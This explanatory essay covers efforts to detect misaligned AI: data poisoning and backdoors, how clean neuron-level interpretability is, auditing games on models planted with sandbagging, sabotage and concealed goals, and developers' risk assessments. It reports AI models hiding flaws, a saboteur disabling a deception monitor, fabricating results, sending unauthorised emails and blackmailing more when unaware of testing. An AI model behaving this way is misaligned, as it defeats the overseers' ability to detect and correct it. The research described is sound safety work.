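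Anthropic used backdoors because it expected a deliberately designed one to take fewer examples to produce than an accidental flaw. If so, a dictionary that can learn the features of a planted backdoor should also be able to learn those of a natural flaw.

Let B be the number of documents needed to plant the backdoor, R the number of occurrences needed to learn a feature, and f the share of the pretraining data that the developer uses. A random sample will contain f × B of the planted documents on average, so the developer needs

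f × B ≥ R, or f ≥ R / B.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of up to 13 billion parameters, so we use 250 for B. R is harder to estimate. If we assume it is 100 and count each document as one occurrence, f must be at least 100/250, or 40%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption:

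| Occurrences needed to learn a feature (assumed) | Minimum share of pretraining data |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 250 | 100% |
| 500 | More than the data contain |

The 40% is also a bare minimum, because a random sample of that size would contain at least 100 of the planted documents only about half the time. For a 99% chance, the developer would need about 47% of the data. If a model's pretraining data contained 15 trillion tokens, 40% would be 6 trillion, and the developer would have to train a dictionary on that much text for every layer.

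Larger models don't make this easier. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. The developer would therefore have to use the same share of a growing amount of text.

Even a developer who did all this might miss the backdoor. A dictionary can be trained on 100 examples of a feature and still not include it. A model may also pick up a flaw in the later stages of training, when it practises tasks and learns to be an assistant, and no amount of pretraining data would contain examples of that flaw. The sketch doesn't specify which stage's data the developer should use. Anthropic thought that missing features would be a hard problem, particularly for backdoors planted through the training data, and that V1.2 might require an impractical number of examples.

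### Features that almost never activate

More data helps only if the dangerous feature is active somewhere in it. Goldowsky-Dill objected to the sketch that features of high concern are almost never active in normal use, and that this leaves very few examples for learning such a feature or for recognising it once the dictionary has learned it.

He suggested several ways to get more examples:

- Learn the features on the model as it was before safety training, and hope that they still work afterwards.
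- Give the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write, and record its activations as it reads them.
- Use jailbreaks to make the model misbehave, and rely on a separate system to block those jailbreaks in real use.
- Steer the model towards misbehaviour, though it isn't clear how to apply a dictionary learned from a steered model to an unsteered one.

All of these work only if a feature learned in one setting also works when the model chooses to do harm by itself. Reading about sabotage and planning it involve many of the same concepts, so an examiner who wants a feature for planning sabotage might end up with one for reading about it. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to think the features were likely to carry over, but would struggle to become highly confident. He wanted them to work through specific cases, such as a model that puts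 a backdoor into the software that runs it, or an oversight model that colludes with the model it is supposed to monitor.

The rule suggested in defense of the sketch combines several features. It would raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not. This would prevent false alarms on most novels. But the blackmail experiment showed that "fictional" can also be a sign that the model suspects a test, in which case the rule might fail to flag a misaligned model.

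### The claim that networks are already clean

Many of these problems come from having to learn a dictionary at all. Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons, the individual units inside a network, seemed unreadable. In a famous example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

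Nick Cammarata, who helped develop this theory and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence. When he looked again at the cat-and-car neuron, he saw a V shape common to cats and cars. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

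Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are the result of what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts detecting something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

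He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but didn't mix unrelated things.

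These results are for image models. For language models, the main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its unit is the neuron pole, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, because a neuron can do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

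The 90% figure depends on several choices about what to count, including whether to count weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to things like voyages in general and steam engines, which someone could count as one job or several. Cammarata says the figure also varies with the layer and with what one regards as "one thing". In the sets he examined more closely, looking at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He doesn't think the exact figure matters much, and included one because early readers felt lost without it.

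The figures of 1.7% and 90% don't show that interpretability improved by that much. The lower one comes from a 2023 OpenAI project on a much older model, GPT-2 XL, and according to the blog thezvi the two aren't comparable. A closer comparison is with Cammarata's new estimate for the same model, reported by Hindustan Times, that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The random error on a sample of that size is only about four percentage points, so most of the doubt is about what counts as one meaning and how differently the two projects measured it.

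### Evidence from the companion paper

A month later Goodfire published a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), that relied less on anyone's judgement of what belongs together. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%, so the strongest 7.8% seem to account for most of its performance.

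They then studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes", each corresponding to a computational role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A few had several unrelated roles, and the paper calls such neurons "genuinely polysemantic".

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

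- Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a given passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description, restricted to strong activations, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

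These tests are much better than asking whether a description looks sensible, because a description can fail them. But the first is fairly easy to pass, because a description such as "Colorado" can separate passages about Colorado from random text without showing whether the neuron also responds to neighbouring states. The simulation leaves 27% of the repairable damage unrepaired, and it doesn't cover weak activations. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so it can't rule out that the activations the researchers switched off have a rare but important function.

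Other researchers had been reaching similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons describe a model's computation about as concisely as a sparse autoencoder's features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron activates for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

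### The dispute over the audit

Several prominent researchers thought the enthusiasm for Cammarata's essay went much too far. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

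Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can name, while ARC wants an explanation that accounts for a network's behaviour. Someone could name the main job of every neuron and still be unable to explain what the network does. ARC doesn't have a full explanation even for a toy network with 432 parameters.

Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the example neurons still looked to him as if they had more than one meaning. This is a serious problem for the 90% figure, because almost any two things have something in common if you look hard enough. Cammarata's best defence is the companion paper's predictions.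 If "V shape" is a real description, it should predict responses to objects nobody has tried yet.

Another criticism concerns size. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each has to keep for every token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of conventional (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

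| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons behind a single token of output fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At one description per second, a person would need more than three days to read about the neurons behind one token of the largest model's output, so a certifier would have to leave most of this reading to other AI models.

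inneratom-ai also questioned the 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model, a shared expert that processes every token, completely untouched. If one includes it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their procedure, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the way the model sorts tokens before the experts see them, but inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked whether this is true of the model that Goodfire tested. None of this tests the 90% claim itself. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to do that.

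Some older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image model, with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata might reply that AlexNet has the same design problems as the original InceptionV1. If so, how tidy neurons are depends on the network's design, and a certifier would have to check it for each new design. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading developers knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those developers' models, whose designs aren't public, but expects at least some of the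 work to carry over.

### What a readable network would change

If Cammarata is right, the first benefit is that a certifier knows what is on the list, because a model has the same fixed set of neurons every time researchers examine it. There is no dictionary to train, so there is no reconstruction error or disagreement between runs. A neuron behind a rare backdoor would be on the list even if it had never been active. This removes at least the original form of the problem that V1.2 was designed to solve.

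Much of that problem returns when researchers write the descriptions, because they have to see what activates a neuron to describe it. Suppose an attacker has hidden 250 documents among 15 trillion tokens of training data, and the researchers search a random 10 billion of those tokens, as many as Tigges and colleagues used. The chance that their sample contains at least one of the documents is about 15%. If the backdoor uses a neuron that also has a harmless main function, the description will probably mention only that function. The agents that write text to activate neurons might discover its role in the backdoor, but they are more likely to find better and better examples of the main function.

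Unexplained neurons are also a problem. If 2–4% of poles remain unexplained, a model with a million poles has 20,000–40,000 that could be doing anything. Language models also have parts other than the neurons in these studies, such as attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another.

Nanda's main worry is that neurons act in combination. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Understanding each neuron perfectly would not reveal this. A million poles can form about 500 billion pairs, and a real plan would presumably involve far more than two. Elhage and colleagues had the same difficulty with lists of features in 2022, and it also applies to lists of neurons.

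In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says that a network becomes easier to understand as researchers explain more of it. As in a crossword, each neuron they explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. The neurons of larger models are also narrower and easier to recognise. He thinks it may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out the parts that matter most for safety. "Deception", for instance, probably consists of smaller pieces that nobody would know to look for in advance. If he is right, the closer researchers came to explaining a whole network, the harder it would be to overlook a mechanism that didn't fit. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

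## Testing the method on models with known flaws

Researchers can check whether an examination would detect a dangerous mechanism only if they know the model has one. Nobody knows the true alignment of a frontier model, so nobody can check whether a verdict about it is correct. Researchers therefore test auditors on model organisms, which are models deliberately given known flaws, without telling the auditors what the flaws are. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes these auditing games as a way to address the problem that nobody can be sure a real audit caught everything.

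### Planting a flaw and hiding it

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms by training four versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 concerning behaviours. Some flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests when they discuss policy, and some write code that passes the test cases without solving the problem.

The researchers first trained the flaw into the models. They trained some on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary, and others on 40,000 documents about made-up evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The second group picked up the behaviour even though the documents only described it.

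Many of the models readily confessed to the flaw when asked, which made them poor substitutes for a model that conceals its aims competently, so the researchers next trained them to hide it. They used an automated system to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the answers to reveal nothing, and trained the flawed models on the rewritten answers. In a tougher version, the training also penalised the original confessions. To check that the flaw had survived, the researchers tested each model in 50 scenarios meant to bring it out. All 56 models still showed the flaw more strongly than Llama without the added training.

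A high score on a test for the intended flaw can still mislead. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend also removing whatever is supposed to trigger the behaviour and seeing whether it stops. One of their models is biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. Without the extra test, they might have unknowingly made a model that diagnoses it in everyone.

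The auditors then examine the model without knowing how the other team trained it. In the AISI game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the rules also barred auditors from working out which public model each organism came from, because comparing the two could have revealed the answer. Finally, someone compares the auditors' conclusion with the planted flaw. In AuditBench, the auditor submits ten predictions, and a language model judges whether any of them describes the right behaviour.

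### Human auditors

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

Only one team lost, so the result can't separate the effect of tools or access from the effect of skill. Anthropic points out that auditors vary in skill and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. A team also can't replay the game, because it would already know the answer. All four teams examined the same model, so the game tested them on only one flaw.

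AISI's game went badly for the auditors. Two of the five models were sandbagging, and the auditors had to identify which. The other team had given some of the models harmless quirks to arouse false suspicion. In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. They classified one model correctly. The only model they were confident about deploying was a sandbagger, and they were suspicious of all three benign models.

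The probes had correctly pointed to that sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors would have done somewhat better if they had relied more on the probes. But the probes also reacted to harmless quirks, and the auditors had no good way to tell which signals to trust.

In the second phase the auditors could also train the models, and they got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing. Training was the most useful technique they tried. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance on that task, although it sometimes improved a benign model too. Auditors can do this without understanding the weights, as long as they have access to them.

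Anthropic has had more success with less access, though against an easier target. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of audit that the company had cited as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage it. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company at more than 97%.

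He did this from what the models wrote and did, without examining their activations. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One of them, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, edited it to stop checking for deception. Even so, the AI agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and was lost in summaries of thousands of them. The researcher found it when he read the most suspicious transcripts himself.

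### What AI auditors gained from looking inside

An AI agent can play the same game many times because each run starts without memory of the answer. Anthropic had agents repeatedly play the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

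Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. This is the best evidence from any of these games that examining a model's internals helps find its flaws. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse elsewhere.

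AuditBench allows a broader comparison, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, audited every flawed model 16 times with each set of tools. With conversation alone, it identified the flaw in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without any access to the flawed model's internals. This tool used a second model to write a wide range of opening passages, which the flawed model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This format may draw out information that the flawed model learned to withhold in conversation.

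Five tools read or changed the organism's activations. Their average effect, compared with conversation alone, depended on how the researchers had trained the organism:

| How the organism learned the flaw | How it learned to hide the flaw | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Training on unrevealing answers | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Training on unrevealing answers | Less than 1 point |
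| Documents | Training that also penalised confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Training that also penalised confessions | −3.8 points |

Internal access helped with the models that were easiest to audit and slightly hurt with those trained hardest to hide their planted behaviours. It helped more in some individual cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about specific laws on AI. In the easiest version to audit, conversation alone exposed it in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. But two tools that didn't use the model's internals each raised it to 15.

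In another case, the organism gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped. The auditor found the flaw by having the organism write the user's side of the conversation. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how it treated people from different companies.

The auditor was part of the problem. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming problems, which was a useful lead, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering the models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable auditor may make better use of the same tools.

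A different experiment at Anthropic, without planted flaws, also found no benefit from access to the model's internals. AI predictors read a transcript and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Predictors that also had an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

Access to the weights may be more useful for changing a model than for reading it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to have known flaws, then trained a small set of additional weights that makes each model describe its own flaw. When they attached this adapter to the AuditBench organisms, which were not used to train it, the AI auditor succeeded in 59% of runs. In the same comparison, the best other tool reached 53%, and the best activation-based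 tool reached 44%.

A replica of the model from the Marks game admitted to 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated the objective behind them.

Adapters may work less well on a real frontier model. An adapter learns from modified copies of a base model, and is best at reporting what the modification added. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a flaw in the base model before making the adapter, the model reported it 8–10% of the time, down from 22–26%. A flaw that arose during a frontier model's own training would also predate the adapter.

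### How low a miss rate a clean record can establish

Even if a developer had a method that did much better than these and caught every planted flaw, a certifier would still want to know its miss rate, the probability that it clears a misaligned model.

Call the miss rate m. The chance of catching n independent flaws in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. If m were large, a perfect record would be unlikely, so the certifier can rule out any value of m that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

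(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, or m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the three model organisms in Anthropic's 2024 sketch, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. A method that missed nearly two-thirds of misaligned models would still catch all three about one time in 20. The same bound applies to the three saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained.

| Planted flaws, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
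|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

If the method catches all n flaws, the bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n for large n, so making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many flaws. With a single miss, 58 flaws caught out of 59, the bound would rise to about 8%, and the method would have to catch 92 out of 93 to bring it back below 5%. By comparison, the best tools on AuditBench failed in about two runs out of five.

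The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. A method that caught all 56 AuditBench organisms would appear to have an upper bound of 5.2%, but the organisms have only 14 behaviours between them. If a method that catches one version of a behaviour always catches the other three, there are 14 independent cases and the bound is 19%. The organisms also share a base model, and in the extreme case where success depended only on that model, there would be one case and the bound would be 95%. Examining each organism 16 times doesn't help, because repetition measures how reliably the auditor finds the same flaw but adds no new ones.

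It also assumes that the planted flaws are a fair sample of the misalignment that training produces. Suppose a developer catches 59 out of 59 planted flaws, but a fifth of naturally misaligned models have flaws of other kinds that the method always misses. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%. More tests on the same kinds of flaw would never bring that limit below 20%.

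Taylor and colleagues tested one team of auditors on ten test models, including those from a practice game, and concluded that they couldn't offer any statistical guarantee. Even with a very low miss rate, the probability that a cleared model is misaligned would also depend on how common misalignment is.

### Whether planted flaws are too easy or too hard to find

Some planted flaws are easy to find because of how researchers planted them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents to hold false beliefs. Auditors could do well just by asking whether the model had any "surprising beliefs", because of quirks in the training documents. The paper recommends that researchers avoid describing planted facts as surprising. A natural flaw would presumably not be labeled that way.

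The training can also leave traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a narrow task changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, and that misalignment that emerged more diffusely might be harder to find. If so, even the modest gains from internal tools on AuditBench might overstate how much those tools would help find such misalignment.

Other planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. AISI's red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about when or how to do it. A model that started underperforming without such training might need to reason about this in writing, where a monitor could catch it. A red team can also build a backdoor with a trigger so specific that hardly any auditor would find it.

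Wang and colleagues found that training a flaw into a model can also damage the model in ways that seem to make the flaw harder to read. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, for example about whether to buy a car. These models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. Wang and colleagues trained the same rules in again using pairs of better and worse answers, instead of single answers to copy, and this undid much of the damage.

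They then tested nine interpretability tools on both sets. One of these, the logit lens, turns activations from the middle of the network directly into words. Its ability to expose the rule tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 organisms, the logit lens again did better on models with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These correlations don't establish that the damage hid the flaws, but some of the poor results for internal tools may be due to the organisms rather than the tools.

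One reply to all this is to make better organisms. Wang and colleagues want researchers to check that an organism keeps its general abilities and that its reasoning and activations still look natural, as well as checking that it has the flaw. They list 11 earlier projects, all of which measured the flaw and none of which fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation. They also suggest blending the organism with the model it came from:

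new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights.

At q = 1 the organism has the full flaw and all the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. The researcher looks for an intermediate value of q that keeps the flaw but removes most of the damage.

Nobody knows which way of planting flaws produces models most like future ones, so Sheshadri and colleagues would instead test each tool on models whose flaws were planted in many different ways, and distrust any tool that works for only one way of planting them.

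Both suggestions would improve the tests, but neither can show that planted flaws are representative of flaws that arise naturally. Wang and colleagues judge how realistic a model organism is by comparing it with the model it came from. If a flaw developed gradually throughout training, there might be no unflawed version to compare against. Checking directly would require a collection of naturally misaligned models, but researchers only know about the ones that existing methods caught.

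### Getting good at the game

Model organisms take work to make, so a developer is likely to use the same few repeatedly while improving its method. The method may then become good at finding those particular flaws. Anthropic warns in its sketch that this can happen even if the blue team never learns how the red team made them.

The usual remedy is to keep some flaws out of development. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 organisms with six of the behaviours and kept the other eight behaviours out of the tuning. But once a developer changes its method in response to a failure on one of the unseen flaws, that flaw is no longer a fair test.

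Changing the method also affects the statistics. Suppose a developer wins 30 games, loses one, improves its method and wins the next 20. Its record is 50 wins and one loss, but the first 31 games tested a method it no longer uses. The 20 wins since then put an upper bound of 14% on its miss rate. To claim a rate below 5%, it would need 39 more wins on new flaws without changing anything. According to the sketch, repeated rounds may be very costly. AI auditors solve only part of this problem, because somebody still has to plant the new flaws.

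### When the auditors have won

Researchers have used very different standards for success. In AISI's game, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign model. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The researcher who caught the three sabotaging models at Anthropic would have met the two probability conditions, since he put the benign models below 50%.

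AuditBench is more lenient, because an auditor succeeds if just one of its ten predictions is right. All 56 organisms have a planted flaw, so the benchmark also can't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. This matters to a certifier, because an auditor that rejected every model would have a miss rate of zero and be useless. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that Llama has problems of its own, and that an auditor gets no credit for reporting them.

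It is also unclear how to score a partial success, such as the adapter that exposed 16 behaviours but not the objective behind them. For deciding whether to release the model, this should probably count as a success, since a developer that learned of even a few of those behaviours would have good reason to stop and investigate. But it should count as a failure if the aim is to establish whether the developer understands its model.

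Anthropic's sketch doesn't specify whether the blue team has won if it loses one game, improves its method and wins the rest. Someone also has to judge whether the red team's flaws could plausibly arise in training. A strict referee might reject all but obvious flaws, and a lenient one might allow backdoors that nobody could be expected to find. A developer that employs both teams and the referee could therefore strongly influence the result, even unintentionally. An outside certifier would want someone other than the developer to choose the flaws, and the rules to be written down before the first game.

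## What assessments of real models have concluded

Developers release models without waiting for a method that wins every auditing game, so they have to reach some verdict on each one. Anthropic publishes a system card with every new model, a long document on its abilities and safety tests. Since February 2026 it has also published risk reports, which weigh the evidence on all of its models together. Its wording for the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment has changed over time:

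| Date | Main models covered | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | "low" |
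| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

None of these assessments concluded that the model is aligned. In its risk reports, Anthropic considers both whether a model would attempt something catastrophic and whether monitoring and security would stop it. The risk can therefore be low even when the model's dispositions are in doubt.

The first verdict came from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for reports that company policy might later require. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and wrote that Anthropic also argued the verdict would hold for future models within a specified scope (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

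### Opus 4.6 and the argument that it couldn't hide

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic was worried about two kinds of misalignment. A model with a coherent misaligned goal would pursue it across many kinds of tasks and try to hide it. A model with context-dependent misalignment would adopt a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and would neither pursue nor hide it elsewhere.

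Anthropic made three claims to argue that Opus 4.6 had no coherent misaligned goal:

- **Training was unlikely to produce one.** Earlier models trained in similar ways had shown no sign of such a goal in wide use. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 score the training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage power-seeking. None scored above 18, apart from a few on which the grading failed.
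- **The alignment assessment found no evidence of one.** It did find that the model was sometimes too eager to finish a task. In rare cases it sent emails without permission, and it sometimes made up results when a software tool failed.
- **The model was very unlikely to be able to hide one.**

Anthropic didn't think any of these claims was enough alone. The second depends heavily on the third, because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model could have fooled the assessors.

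Examining the model's internals could help most here, but Anthropic wrote that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to make a definitive assessment by studying the model in isolation. It compared this to neuroscience, where researchers can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive.

Anthropic relied instead on evidence that Opus 4.6 was bad at concealment. In one test, researchers told the model to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. In another, they replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that it wasn't hiding a second line of thought in the exact wording. It also still made simple mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files. Anthropic thought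 that a model this unreliable would have slipped up somewhere if it had been hiding something.

These tests had gaps. One was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it, but the researchers couldn't get the model to make a proper attempt and put no confidence in the result. Anthropic also found that the model could do some useful computation while processing meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3", that researchers had substituted for its written reasoning. Anthropic thought this hidden computation was much weaker than step-by-step written reasoning.

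Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining the model by hand and with AI agents. Anthropic thought this would probably have caught a coherent misaligned goal that was active in a wide range of contexts. It didn't think the work was likely to catch context-dependent misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the behavioural evidence leaves a 2% chance that the model has a coherent misaligned goal and a 10% chance that it has a dangerous context-dependent one. Suppose the internal investigation would catch 80% of coherent goals and 10% of context-dependent ones, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the two probabilities become:

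coherent: (0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) = 0.4%

context-dependent: (0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90) = 9.1%

Evidence from the investigation makes a coherent misaligned goal about five times less likely, but barely changes the likelihood of context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic considered its case against context-dependent misalignment the weaker of the two, and wrote the rest of the report on the assumption that Opus 4.6 might have rare forms of it that nobody had discovered.

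The interpretability work is one of seven kinds of support Anthropic gives for the third claim. Anthropic would probably have reached the same verdict on Opus 4.6 without it, though an alarming result could have changed the verdict. METR reviewed an unredacted sabotage report on the same model in March and found the evidence generally clear, but thought further analysis would improve the report in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

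### Suppressing awareness of tests

Anthropic regards test awareness as the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, and it uses model internals most directly to address this problem. In Grosse's sketch, the developer steers a model into believing that nobody is monitoring it. Anthropic's actual experiments are simpler. Researchers find directions in the activations related to recognising a test, suppress them, and rerun the test to see whether the model behaves worse.

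The blackmail experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides the clearest published numbers, which are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. From the 180 unmodified runs alone, an evaluator could have calculated with 95% confidence that the model would attempt blackmail in fewer than 1.7% of such runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 7% of runs. Some of the increase might be a side effect of interfering with the network, but the 1.7% estimate would be misleading if the model behaved differently when it believed the situation was real.

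Anthropic ran most of its important tests of Opus 4.6 both with and without this kind of suppression. It concluded that the model's reasoning about whether it was being tested had a moderate effect, mainly on its willingness to go along with harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing test awareness led to "modest increases" in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The update gives no figures for these effects, so "modest" could mean one percentage point or ten.

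The increase didn't count against the verdict, because the update covers only harm that a model causes autonomously, not deliberate misuse. A large increase in deception would have been much harder to dismiss.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. Other research supports the method in general, but nobody has shown that it works in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also didn't use the method in its most realistic tests, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's code.

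Anthropic therefore guarded against test awareness mainly by watching what the model did when staff used it for real work. That work contains no test for the model to recognise, but it may not include the strange or extreme situations in which a model might behave worst. The suppression experiments provided some of the only evidence about those situations. Anthropic's case would have been weaker without them, though it would probably still have called the risk very low.

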